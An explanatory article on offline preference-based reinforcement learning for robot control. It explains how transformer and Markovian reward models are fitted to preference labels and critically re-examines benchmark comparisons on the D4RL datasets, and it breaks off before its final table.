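# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning and how much its benchmarks depend on the preference labels

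## Learning a robot policy from recorded data and comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually for a robot, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and judgements about which of two recorded segments is better. No engineer has to write a formula for good performance, and the robot does not practise while it learns. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) posed the problem in this form. Later work has added more elaborate models of the judgements, including some that use transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Researchers mostly compare these models by how well the finished controller scores in a simulator. On many of the standard datasets, though, a controller scores about as well when zeros or noise replace what the model learned from the judgements.

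### States, rewards and policies

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that must move forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each short time step, the controller reads the robot's state (the positions and speeds of its body and joints) and chooses an action (the torques to apply at the joints). The simulator then returns the next state and a reward, a number that increases with the robot's forward speed. The state, action, reward and next state together form a transition. A sequence of transitions from start to finish is a trajectory, or episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step that came before it. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return.

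Most algorithms do this by way of values. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that a policy can expect from that state onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. A Hopper that leans far forward at full speed may earn a high reward on the current step and still be in a state of low value, because it is about to fall. A recursion ties the two quantities together, with s′ for the next state:

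Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′), averaged over the next states that can follow.

The value of an action therefore depends on an estimate of the value of what comes next. This estimate is the main technical difficulty in offline learning.

### Why a robot might have only recordings

In online reinforcement learning, the robot runs its current policy, records the outcome, updates the policy and runs it again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this loop is expensive in robotics and dangerous in settings such as driving and healthcare. A physical Hopper, for example, would fall repeatedly early in training. Off-policy methods need less new data because they keep old experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly, but they still collect some. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from a fixed dataset, collected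 once with a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and runs on the robot only after it is fully trained. Engineers can also reuse large existing logs this way.

Defining the reward is a separate difficulty. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) mentions thermal cameras, accelerometers and motion trackers among the equipment that engineers have installed just to compute one. Even for steady walking, someone has to decide how much speed is worth how much energy and how upright the torso should be. Saying which of two clips looks better is much easier. However, earlier preference methods had the robot or a simulator produce the clips, which brings back the cost and the danger. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), the journal version of the 2021 work, takes the clips from the recordings instead, so a person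 only has to watch a replay of what the robot has already done.

### From comparisons to a reward, and from the reward to a policy

The method, named Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL) in the journal version, starts from a dataset of states, actions and next states without rewards. It first fits a reward function to comparisons, then trains a policy on that function. Most later methods keep these two stages.

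The first stage begins by cutting the trajectories into segments and forming a pool of segment pairs. A person or a program then labels some of the pairs by preference. Kim and colleagues write the label as y, which is 1 if the second segment is better, 0 if the first is better, and 0.5 if they are equally good. They choose which pairs to label at random. OPRL instead trains several reward models from different random starting points and scores each candidate pair as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favour the first segment, so an even split scores highest. It then gets a label for the highest-scoring pair, retrains the models with the new label, and repeats.

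Shin and colleagues used few labels. In a simple maze, they began with 5 random pairs and added 1 per round. For HalfCheetah, a running robot whose state takes 17 numbers to describe, they began with 50 pairs and added 10 per round.

A reward model, in the usual case a small neural network, turns a state and action into a number. (OPRL's own formula uses the state alone.) A reward of this kind is Markovian: it depends on the current step and on nothing that happened before, an assumption that the transformer models drop. To connect the numbers with the labels, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over segment A, and R(B) for the sum over segment B. The probability that the labeller prefers B is then

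P(B over A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the rewards in B add up to 5 and those in A to 4. The exponentials of these totals are about 148.4 and 54.6, which sum to 203.0, and 148.4 / 203.0 is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that B wins about three comparisons in four.

Training adjusts the network to make the actual labels probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy, averaged over all labelled pairs:

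loss = −[(1 − y) log P(A over B) + y log P(B over A)].

The loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose B, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose A. In the second case, the next update moves the two sums closer together, and repeated updates eventually reverse their order. Every step of a segment receives the same push because only the sum enters the formula. A label doesn't indicate which moment in the clip decided the choice, so that has to be learned from many overlapping comparisons.

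The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so totals of 105 and 104 also give 0.73. When segments have equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step therefore changes no predictions, and the labels don't determine the overall level of the reward. That level matters for a robot whose episode ends when it falls. The robot maximizes its total reward by staying up if it receives plus one per step, but by falling immediately if it receives minus one. A reward of zero everywhere predicts 0.5 for every pair, with a loss of 0.69 each time, so it predicts preferences no better than chance.

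The labeller can be a program instead of a person. For their main benchmark experiments, Shin and colleagues used a program that adds up the true reward supplied with the benchmark over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. Kim and colleagues call such a program a scripted teacher and note that it is an extreme case of the Bradley-Terry model. As both sums are multiplied by an ever larger constant, the probability of 0.73 in the example approaches 1. A scripted teacher needs the true reward, which the method is supposed to do without, so it is a tool for testing. It doesn't make the mistakes that a tired or inattentive person makes.

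In the second stage, the fitted model assigns a reward to every transition in the dataset, including the great majority that no one compared. In the small maze, 15 labels determine the rewards of a million transitions. Any offline algorithm can then train a policy on the dataset with these rewards. The algorithm uses the rewards as if they were correct, including any errors the model made, and does not use the preference labels again. To evaluate the policy, experimenters run it in the simulator and add up the true reward.

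### Why offline algorithms are pessimistic

Standard value-based algorithms do badly on a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) gives the usual target for Q(s, a) as the reward plus γ times the largest Q-value of any action in the next state. The network is trained only on recorded actions, so it has to extrapolate for the others. Suppose that in some state the dataset contains two actions worth 10 and 9, and the network mistakenly estimates 14 for a third action that isn't in the dataset. The maximum is then 14, which raises the estimate for the preceding state, then the one before that, and the policy learns to steer towards an action whose real value may be very low.

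Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) observe in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a robot learning online would try the action and the disappointing result would correct the estimate, but offline it never gets that result. The damage is large in practice. In *D4RL*, the paper that introduced the field's most widely used collection of datasets, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) ran the online algorithm soft actor-critic on recorded data without modification. On medium-quality HalfCheetah data it scored −4.3, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, while plain imitation of the same recordings scored 36.1. On the corresponding Hopper data, soft actor-critic scored 0.8 and imitation scored 29.0.

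Offline algorithms are designed to be pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to actions and states that the dataset does not cover. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes them as optimizing a lower bound on performance, with a penalty for actions that lead out of the data. Some algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and others reduce the values of rarely visited state-action pairs or train against a worst-case estimate. The penalty depends on what the dataset covers and applies whatever rewards are attached to the transitions.

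Six methods recur in the experiments:

- Behaviour cloning fits the policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning and uses no reward.
- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the algorithm in most of the OPRL experiments, also imitates, but gives more weight to recorded actions whose subsequent return exceeded the estimated value of the state.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, learns values from recorded actions only, with a tilt towards the better ones, and then extracts a policy by weighted imitation.
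- Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises those for recorded actions, so that the policy's estimated value stays below its true value.
- Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) trains the policy against whichever value function, among those consistent with the data, makes it look worst beside the recorded behaviour.
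- Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions and a requested return, without estimating values.

Kim and colleagues, and others after them, chose IQL for the second stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three fits. One learns V(s) from the Q-values of recorded actions, another learns Q from the reward plus γV(s′), and the last learns the policy by imitation, with weights that grow with Q − V. The first fit uses an asymmetric squared error called an expectile loss, which gives errors weight τ where the action is better than V and weight 1 − τ where it is worse. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 10 and 6, an ordinary average gives 8. With τ at 0.7 the fitted value is 8.8, and with τ at 0.9 it is 9.6, close to the value of the best recorded action. IQL never computes the value of an action outside the dataset,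 so it avoids unfamiliar actions without an explicit penalty, and the imitation step keeps the policy near the data.

### The D4RL datasets

Nearly all the evidence on learned rewards comes from D4RL. Each D4RL task pairs a training dataset with a simulator for evaluation. Its three most used robots move in a vertical plane. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a long horizontal body. For each robot, the later experiments use five datasets that differ in the skill of the policy that produced them. The dataset sizes are those of the first release.

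| Dataset | How it came about | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | A policy whose online training stopped part-way | 1 million |
| medium-replay | Everything recorded during training up to the medium level | about 201,000 (Hopper), 101,000 (HalfCheetah, Walker2d) |
| medium-expert | Equal parts of expert data and data from a partly trained policy | 2 million |
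| expert | A near-optimal policy | about 1 million |

Hopper and Walker2d episodes stop as soon as the robot falls or otherwise reaches a bad state, while a HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues plotted each trajectory's length against its score and showed that longer trajectories score higher in most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets. In HalfCheetah, length cannot distinguish good trajectories from bad ones.

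An algorithm has to treat the two kinds of ending differently. No reward can follow a fall, so the value of the future is zero. When a time limit cuts off a healthy run, the future is just missing from the record. Treating one kind of ending as the other biases the value estimates. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for storing the two signals separately in *Minari*, a new library of reinforcement learning datasets.

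Unlike most locomotion tasks, the remaining tasks require a policy to join a piece of one recorded journey to a piece of another, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. From recordings of A to B and of B to C, the policy should learn to go from A to C. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed goal, but the recordings show it travelling between randomly chosen points under a hand-written controller. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. On its four medium and large datasets, behaviour cloning scored 0.0 in the original tests, and CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2.

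In the Kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to put a microwave, a kettle, a light and a cabinet into a desired arrangement. The "complete" dataset contains only 3,680 transitions, from demonstrations of the whole task in order. Some trajectories in the "partial" dataset solve the task, but none in the "mixed" dataset do. The collection also includes tasks with a simulated hand and two road-traffic problems, one of which, a highway merge, is used in the OPRL experiments.

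To compare tasks with different reward scales, Fu and colleagues convert each policy's true return into a normalized score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

For Hopper, the expert's return is 3,234.3 and a random policy's is about −20, so the imitation policy above, with a return of 923.5, scores 29.0. The "expert" varies by task. For the locomotion robots it is a policy trained online with soft actor-critic, for Maze2D it is the controller that produced the data, and for AntMaze and Kitchen it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A policy can therefore score above 100 on tasks where it is possible to beat the reference.

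D4RL was still the default benchmark in November 2026, according to Younis and colleagues, although its datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains. They have regenerated many of the tasks on current software, and the new scores differ from the old ones. Behaviour cloning scored 0.0 on the four harder AntMaze datasets in 2020, but scores between 16.0 and 36.7 on the new versions. The new data comes from a different maze implementation and fresh runs of the planner, and Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint reached during training, which raises every method's score. Their separate locomotion datasets use stronger experts, with 1.34 times the old reference return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 there means a faster robot than in D4RL.

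## How transformer reward models read a trajectory

The standard reward model assumes that the reward is Markovian and that a person judging a segment weighs every step equally. Kim and colleagues designed Preference Transformer to avoid both assumptions.

### When the current step is not enough

People watch segments as short videos, and what happens early in a clip can change what they think of a later moment. The recorded state may also leave out something that matters. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes a small navigation task with this property. An agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key somewhere else, but the state contains only the agent's x and y position, so the same state can be worth something in one trajectory and nothing in another.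 A network that scored each step separately predicted the total return of new trajectories with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for a network with a memory.

A Markovian reward cannot express some preferences. Suppose a robot turns left or right twice, its state does not record the first turn, and a person prefers segments in which both turns go the same way. At the second step, left must earn more than right for left-left to beat left-right, but less than right for right-right to beat right-left. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that in some environments no Markovian reward can reproduce certain orderings of trajectories. They also doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning, since the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

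To support unequal weights, Kim and colleagues cite psychological work on how strongly people respond to remarkable moments, and an eye-tracking study of video-game players. The players took longer to decide, and moved their eyes more, in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty. The eye-tracking study is indirect support because the players were choosing their next move rather than comparing two finished clips.

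Preference Transformer keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted score. For a segment of n steps, the score is

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

The reward rₜ depends on all states and actions from the start of the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including what comes after step t. If each reward depends only on the current step and all weights equal 1, the model reduces to the standard one. Both models use the same training loss.

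A reward model can drop either assumption without the other. The main baseline in Kim and colleagues' experiments, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), uses history but adds up its rewards with equal weight. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the version by Early and colleagues, a small network turns the state and action into features, the LSTM updates its hidden state from them, and a final network computes the reward from the hidden state and the features. Because the features also reach the final network directly, the hidden state only has to record the past. Early and colleagues trained this model on known returns, while Kim and colleagues trained it on preference labels and doubled its hidden dimensions.

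Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead use a Markovian reward in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they give a step more weight the closer it is to some step in an expert demonstration.

### From a segment to a weighted score

A segment in Kim and colleagues' experiments has 100 steps, or about three seconds of video. Preference Transformer turns it into a score in five stages:

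1. A linear layer converts each state into an embedding, a vector of 256 numbers, and another does the same for each action. This gives 200 vectors. The network adds a learned position vector to each, with the same one for the state and action of a given step.
2. A causal transformer, of the type used in GPT language models, combines these vectors by self-attention: each position takes in information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes from their content. A mask blocks all later positions. The output for step t, xₜ, therefore summarises the segment up to step t.
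3. The preference attention layer applies three linear maps to each xₜ. They produce a key vector kₜ, a query vector qₜ and a value rₜ. In ordinary attention the value is a vector too, but here it is a single number, the reward.
4. For each step i, the layer takes the inner product of qᵢ with every key. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) converts the results into positive shares aᵢ₁ to aᵢₙ that sum to one. The output for step i is zᵢ = aᵢ₁r₁ + … + aᵢₙrₙ.
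5. The average of the n outputs is the score S.

The weights follow from the last two stages. Averaging the outputs gives

S = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ aᵢₜ rₜ = Σₜ [(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢₜ] rₜ.

The term in brackets is the weight wₜ, the average share that step t receives across all n queries. Each query's shares sum to one, so the weights sum to (1/n) × n = 1. The preference attention layer has no causal mask, so a fall at the end of a clip can change the weight of a step near the beginning.

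Take a segment of three steps with rewards 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1, and suppose the attention shares are these:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Output z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | |
| Shares from query 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Shares from query 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Shares from query 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Weight (column average) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |

The score is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, which is also the average of the three outputs. With equal weights of one third, it would be 0.43. A steady segment that earns 0.5 at every step scores 0.5 under any weights. The weighted model gives the first segment a 54% chance of beating the steady one, while the equally weighted model gives it 48%. Only the weighted model therefore predicts the choice of a labeller who prefers the first segment because of its one good moment.

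Weights also determine how much a label changes each step's reward. The change is proportional to the step's weight instead of equal for all steps, so the middle step's reward changes three times as much as either neighbour's.

The transformer reward model needs a much larger network than a Markovian one. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) reports that complete systems, including the networks that learn the policy, have about 2.94 million parameters with Preference Transformer, 0.51 million with the LSTM and 0.35 million with a Markovian reward network. The paper's own system has no reward network and 0.28 million parameters, so the transformer accounts for roughly 2.7 million and the Markovian network for about 70,000. Kim and colleagues fitted both to between 100 and 1,000 human labels per dataset.

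Researchers disagree about whether the learned weights mean anything. Kim and colleagues plotted rewards and weights for two segments from a large AntMaze dataset, one successful and one failed. The weights spiked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over, and the reward rose as the robot approached the goal. Gao, Shi and colleagues consider the weights hard to interpret, because the labels apply only to whole segments. In their plot of a segment from a task where a robot arm closes a box, the ordinary model's rewards were almost flat, and Preference Transformer's varied more but were still far from the true reward. Flat rewards are enough to fit the labels. If one 100-step segment earns 0.05 more per step than another, the totals differ by 5, and the model gives a probability above 99% that the segment with the higher total is preferred.

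The formula also makes the weights ambiguous, because the score depends only on the products of weights and rewards. In the example, equal weights with rewards of 0.12, 1.8 and 0.06 give the same three products, and so the same score of 0.66. A real network is more constrained because it has to fit many segments at once, but good predictions alone don't show that it has separated weight from reward correctly.

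### What the policy learner receives

That division matters because policy learning uses only the rewards. To label a transition in the dataset, Kim and colleagues feed the model the 100 most recent transitions, ending with the current one, and take the value rₜ at the last position. They discard the weights, but suggest that future work could use them to choose which pairs to label or to stabilise Q-learning.

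The policy learner can therefore rank segments differently from the preference model. In the three-step example, it receives rewards of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1, which total 1.3, while the steady segment gives it 1.5. It would rank the steady segment higher, contradicting the label that the weighted score predicted correctly. With the alternative rewards of 0.12, 1.8 and 0.06, the total is 1.98 and the ranking agrees with the label. So two models that predict a label equally well can lead the policy learner to rank the same pair in opposite orders.

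Hejna and Sadigh also object that the rewards depend on history, while IQL, the algorithm that receives them, assumes that they are Markovian. They call this "theoretically inconsistent". In the key-and-treasure task, suppose a step in the treasure zone earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, and the agent has the key in half of the recordings. The Q-network's input is only the position and action, so at best it treats the reward as 0.5. Training a policy on these values therefore does not favor fetching the key.

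One solution is to give the policy the missing information. Early and colleagues append the LSTM's hidden state to the state the agent observes, which makes the reward Markovian again. Agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and did better on two of five tasks. Agents given the true reward but not the hidden information did poorly. This approach is harder with a transformer because it has no compact hidden state to pass on, which is the reason Early and colleagues gave for preferring LSTMs.

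Kim and colleagues tried a minimal version of this by giving the policy and value networks one extra input, the reward predicted at the previous step. Average scores fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on locomotion. They attribute the drop to IQL's settings, which were tuned for Markovian problems. A single number also carries very little information about 99 earlier steps, so the experiment is only weak evidence about policies with a proper memory.

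The mismatch also has a practical defense. When the same state and action appear with different rewards, the Q-network in effect learns from their average over the recorded histories, and that average is a Markovian reward. Averaging loses little if the state already contains most of what matters for the reward. This is plausible for ordinary walking, where the state includes the positions and speeds of the joints, but less so for the double backflip that Kim and colleagues taught Hopper, because a single state doesn't show how many rotations the robot has completed.

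But if the average loses little, history-dependent rewards need a justification other than their greater expressive power. Preference Transformer also did well with scripted teachers, whose labels come from a Markovian reward with equal weights. Kim and colleagues expect that history helps the model produce a better-shaped reward that is easier to learn from. Good scores are therefore not evidence that people judge clips the way the formula assumes.

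Hejna and Sadigh's own method removes the inconsistency by removing the reward network. The recursion that defines Q can be solved for the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′), averaged over the next states.

The method, Inverse Preference Learning, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the Q-function to the labels directly. It penalizes large implied rewards because the labels don't determine the overall level of the reward, and the Q-values could otherwise grow without limit. The implied reward depends only on the current state and action, so the two parts of the method agree, but this brings back the Markovian assumption.

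### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Preference Transformer bases its rewards on past events in the trajectory. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue that the future matters more for assigning credit, because people judge an action by how it turned out. For example, buying a lottery ticket looks like an excellent decision in a clip that ends with a jackpot.

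They illustrate the problem with a gambling task from *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), a paper on algorithms such as Decision Transformer that imitate the actions which preceded a high return. Such algorithms do badly when the high return came from luck. In the task, a risky action leads to a good state with a probability of 10% and to a bad state with a probability of 90%. A safe action always leads to a neutral state worth 0 and is the better choice on average. The reward model gets four labels:

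- Risky with a good outcome beats safe (this label appears twice).
- Risky with a good outcome beats risky with a bad outcome.
- Safe beats risky with a bad outcome.

Every label is correct, but three of the five risky clips end well, compared with one in ten in real play. Suppose a Markovian model starts with all rewards at zero, so that each label raises the rewards of the winner's steps and lowers those of the loser's steps by the same amount. Two wins over the safe action raise the risky action's reward twice, and one loss lowers it once. The comparison between two risky clips has no net effect on it. The first update therefore raises the reward of the risky action and lowers that of the safe one.

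Later updates do not have to correct this, since the labels only constrain the totals. Both of these solutions fit all four labels, and equally well:

| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the risky action | 1 | −1 |
| Reward in the good state | 2 | 4 |
| Reward in the bad state | −3 | −1 |
| Reward for the safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Reward in the neutral state | 0 | 0 |
| Total, risky with a good outcome | 3 | 3 |
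| Total, risky with a bad outcome | −2 | −2 |

Solution 1 rates the risky action above the safe one, and solution 2 does the reverse. Gao, Fang and colleagues trained a Markovian model 500 times from different random seeds. It predicted all the labels correctly in every run, but gave the risky action the higher reward in almost half of them.

This error in assigning credit doesn't have to produce a bad policy. With either solution, the risky action leads to an average total of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.5, so an algorithm that estimates the values of later states accurately will choose the safe action. Gao, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the Markovian model may still lead to the best policy, but they claim that a reward that assigns credit correctly is more robust, which matters when value estimates are poor.

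Hindsight Preference Learning gives the reward network a description of the next few steps, five by default, as well as the current state and action. The raw states and actions of those steps would be too much data, so a variational auto-encoder learns to compress them into a short code and reconstruct them from it. Its encoder is a transformer with the mask reversed, so each step takes in information only from itself and later steps. Another network, the prior, learns which codes are likely to follow a given state and action. The auto-encoder and the prior train on the full unlabelled dataset. The reward network then trains on the preference labels, using the codes of what actually happened in each clip.

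To label the dataset for policy learning, the method draws 20 codes from the prior for each state and action and averages the resulting rewards. Suppose the network has learned to give the risky action a reward of 3 before a good outcome and −2 before a bad one. If the prior matches the true odds, the average is −1.5, below the safe action's 0. In the same 500-seed test, the method consistently rated the safe action higher. Its unlabelled data came from random choices between the two actions, so the prior could learn how often the risky action fails even though the labelled clips misrepresented that rate.

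The final reward depends only on the current state and action, so Hejna and Sadigh's objection does not apply. But the prior describes how the recorded policy usually continued, which may differ from what a better policy would do after the same action. IQL also adds the value of later states to a reward that already reflects later outcomes, so the same outcome can count more than once. Looking further ahead generally improved the results up to a point, after which they fluctuated and declined. Gao, Fang and colleagues think this is because longer futures are harder to compress accurately.

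### Several experts in one reward model

Recent transformer designs have gone back to an unweighted sum of rewards. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes states and actions as separate sequences, on the grounds that a person may care about how the two fit together, such as the angle at which a gripper approaches an object. One causal transformer handles the states and another the actions. A joint stage then applies cross-attention, in which each state takes in information from the actions so far and each action from the states so far. The reward for each step is the average of the two results. *PrefMMT* uses no explicit weights, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the attention layers already build a step's importance into its reward. If so, the policy learner receives that importance too, whereas Preference Transformer discards it.

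*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to labels from many people who may judge by different standards. One annotator may care most about a stable gait and another about speed, and a single reward model has to fit a compromise between them. PrefMoE instead uses a mixture of experts, a network with several parallel parts and a router that sets how much each part contributes. The experts are four versions of the joint stage, each with its own parameters and its own reward for every step. They share one state transformer and one action transformer, because Yuan and colleagues expect people to differ mainly in how they judge states and actions together.

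The router averages the shared representations over the whole segment and computes four positive weights, one per expert, that sum to one. The reward for a step is the weighted sum of the experts' rewards. For example, if two experts score a segment 3 and 1 with weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the other two weights are negligible, the segment's score is about 2.5. With only one expert, the model is identical to PrefMMT.

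During training, the router can learn to use one expert and ignore the others. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues add a penalty equal to 0.01 times the sum, over the four experts, of the squared difference between each expert's average contribution and one quarter. If the router used only one expert, the penalty would be 0.0075, which is small beside the loss of 0.69 for a model that predicts at chance, but without it the router collapsed onto a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data. On locomotion datasets with labels from 100 annotators, going from one expert to four raised the average score by 6.9 points.

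The router's only input is the segment, so it can learn that people judge some kinds of segment by stability and others by speed, but it can't distinguish between annotators. When two annotators give opposite labels to the same pair, PrefMoE makes one prediction for both, and the best it can do is 50%. Modelling their separate standards would require the annotator's identity as an input. PrefMoE also computes its rewards from a sliding window of recent transitions and passes them to IQL. Like Preference Transformer, it therefore uses history-dependent rewards with a Markovian algorithm, which is a mismatch.

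## What comparisons of reward models on the standard datasets reported

Kim and colleagues tested Preference Transformer by changing the reward and keeping the rest of the training fixed. On each dataset, they fitted three reward models to the same human labels: a two-layer Markovian network, the LSTM and the transformer. They then used IQL, with its published settings, to train a policy on each model's rewards and another on the true reward as a reference. They ran every combination of dataset and reward eight times with different random seeds.

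The test covered four datasets in each of three domains: AntMaze, locomotion (medium-replay and medium-expert data for Hopper and Walker2d), and Robosuite, a simulator in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can into a bin. Each Robosuite dataset records either one skilled operator or six operators of varying skill steering the arm.

Kim and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves. They labelled 100 pairs for each medium-maze, medium-expert and skilled-operator dataset, 500 for each medium-replay and mixed-operator dataset, and 1,000 for each large-maze dataset. Labelling took at most ten minutes for most datasets, but between one and two hours for the medium-expert and large-maze datasets. The table gives average normalized scores for AntMaze and locomotion, and success rates in percent for Robosuite.

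| Domain | True reward | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robosuite | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that only the transformer comes close to the true reward, and that the other models fail on the hard tasks.

### The datasets behind the averages

The locomotion result depends heavily on one dataset. On Hopper medium-replay, policies averaged 84.5 with the transformer's rewards and 11.6 with the Markovian model's. This gap accounts for 18.2 of the 21.3 points between the two locomotion averages. On the other three datasets, policies averaged 83.5 with the transformer's rewards and 79.4 with the Markovian model's.

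The 11.6 is an average over eight runs with a standard deviation of 30.3. Scores on this task cannot go far below zero, so most runs must have ended near zero while one or two did much better. Seven runs at about 1 and one at about 86 would give almost the same figures.

Such failures can occur even when the model ranks the clips correctly, because it can still set the overall level of the reward so low that falling early gives the highest total reward. Kim and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards before policy training, using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, to make IQL more stable. The final score depends on this rescaling as well as on the reward model.

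On Walker2d medium-expert, the averages for all four rewards lie between 107.8 and 110.4, and the true reward has the lowest, so this dataset can't separate good reward models from mediocre ones. Hopper medium-expert can't either, because its scores vary too much. The true reward averaged 73.6 there (standard deviation 41.5), the transformer 69.0 (33.9), and the Markovian model 57.8 (23.7). The 11-point gap between the two models has a standard error of about 15, so chance could easily have produced it.

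The best evidence for the transformer comes from AntMaze, where it beat the Markovian model on all four datasets, by between 14 and 46 points. The LSTM came within 8 points of the transformer on one medium maze but scored 0.0 in every run on one large maze. The differences were small in Robosuite, and the Markovian model scored higher than the transformer on one of the two cube-lifting datasets (91.0 against 86.8).

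Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a scripted teacher. The transformer still scored highest on AntMaze, with 50.0 against 39.0 for the LSTM and 26.3 for the Markovian model. On locomotion, the LSTM scored highest with 85.6, followed by the transformer with 80.1 and the Markovian model with 79.6. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to differences between human and scripted judgements. Run-to-run variation is another possible cause, because on Hopper medium-expert alone the transformer's score fell from 69.0 to 39.1, with standard deviations of about 30 in both cases.

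Each of these comparisons uses the same recordings and policy algorithm for every reward, so a difference well beyond the run-to-run variation must come from the rewards, including their scale. Training on the true reward gives a rough idea of the best score IQL can reach. But Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on zeros, a constant or noise, which would have shown what IQL scores without any useful reward. So when a learned reward does as well as the true one, the reward model may have learned the task, or IQL may reach that score on the dataset with almost any reward.

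### Reruns by other researchers

Hejna and Sadigh trained their own Markovian reward model on the human labels for the eight locomotion and Robosuite datasets, and again used IQL to learn the policy. They ran five seeds and copied the transformer's scores from Kim and colleagues. Their Markovian model averaged 87.8 on locomotion and 79.7 on Robosuite. Both averages were higher than the transformer's and slightly higher than those obtained with the true reward. The Markovian model beat the transformer on five of the eight datasets.

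Hejna and Sadigh credit the Markovian model's performance to careful tuning and data augmentation, in which they trained on random sub-sections of the labelled segments. They found that the model's policies did worse when its reward network trained for too few or too many steps. A large part of the transformer's original advantage outside AntMaze may therefore have come from poor tuning of the Markovian model. Since Hejna and Sadigh did not retune the transformer, their comparison doesn't show that the Markovian model is better.

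Inverse Preference Learning, the method proposed in the same paper, has no reward network and averaged 79.1 on locomotion and 79.3 on Robosuite. It beat the transformer on five datasets, in one case by less than half a point. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 9.1 for the transformer and 8.2 for the retrained Markovian model.

Two of their other results show that a score can depend only loosely on the quality of the reward model. One baseline used a very crude model, a linear function of random projections of the state and action. It scored 85.1 on Hopper medium-expert, 16 points above the transformer, and 99.6 on Walker2d medium-expert, but only 10.3 on Walker2d medium-replay. Inverse Preference Learning uses a penalty to keep its Q-values from growing without limit. Removing that penalty lowered the score on Hopper medium-replay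 from 73.6 to 10.4 with the same labels, so a very low score can come from unstable policy training.

They also tested both their methods on five robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, with between 500 and 4,000 scripted labels. Scores mostly rose with the number of labels. For example, the Markovian model's success rate at opening a drawer went from 65.9% to 94.6%. However, the policy trained only on the labelled segments, so more labels also meant more recorded behaviour to learn from, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

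Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, retrained the transformer using eight seeds and, for locomotion, the same human labels. The next table shows their results beside the earlier ones, with standard deviations across runs.

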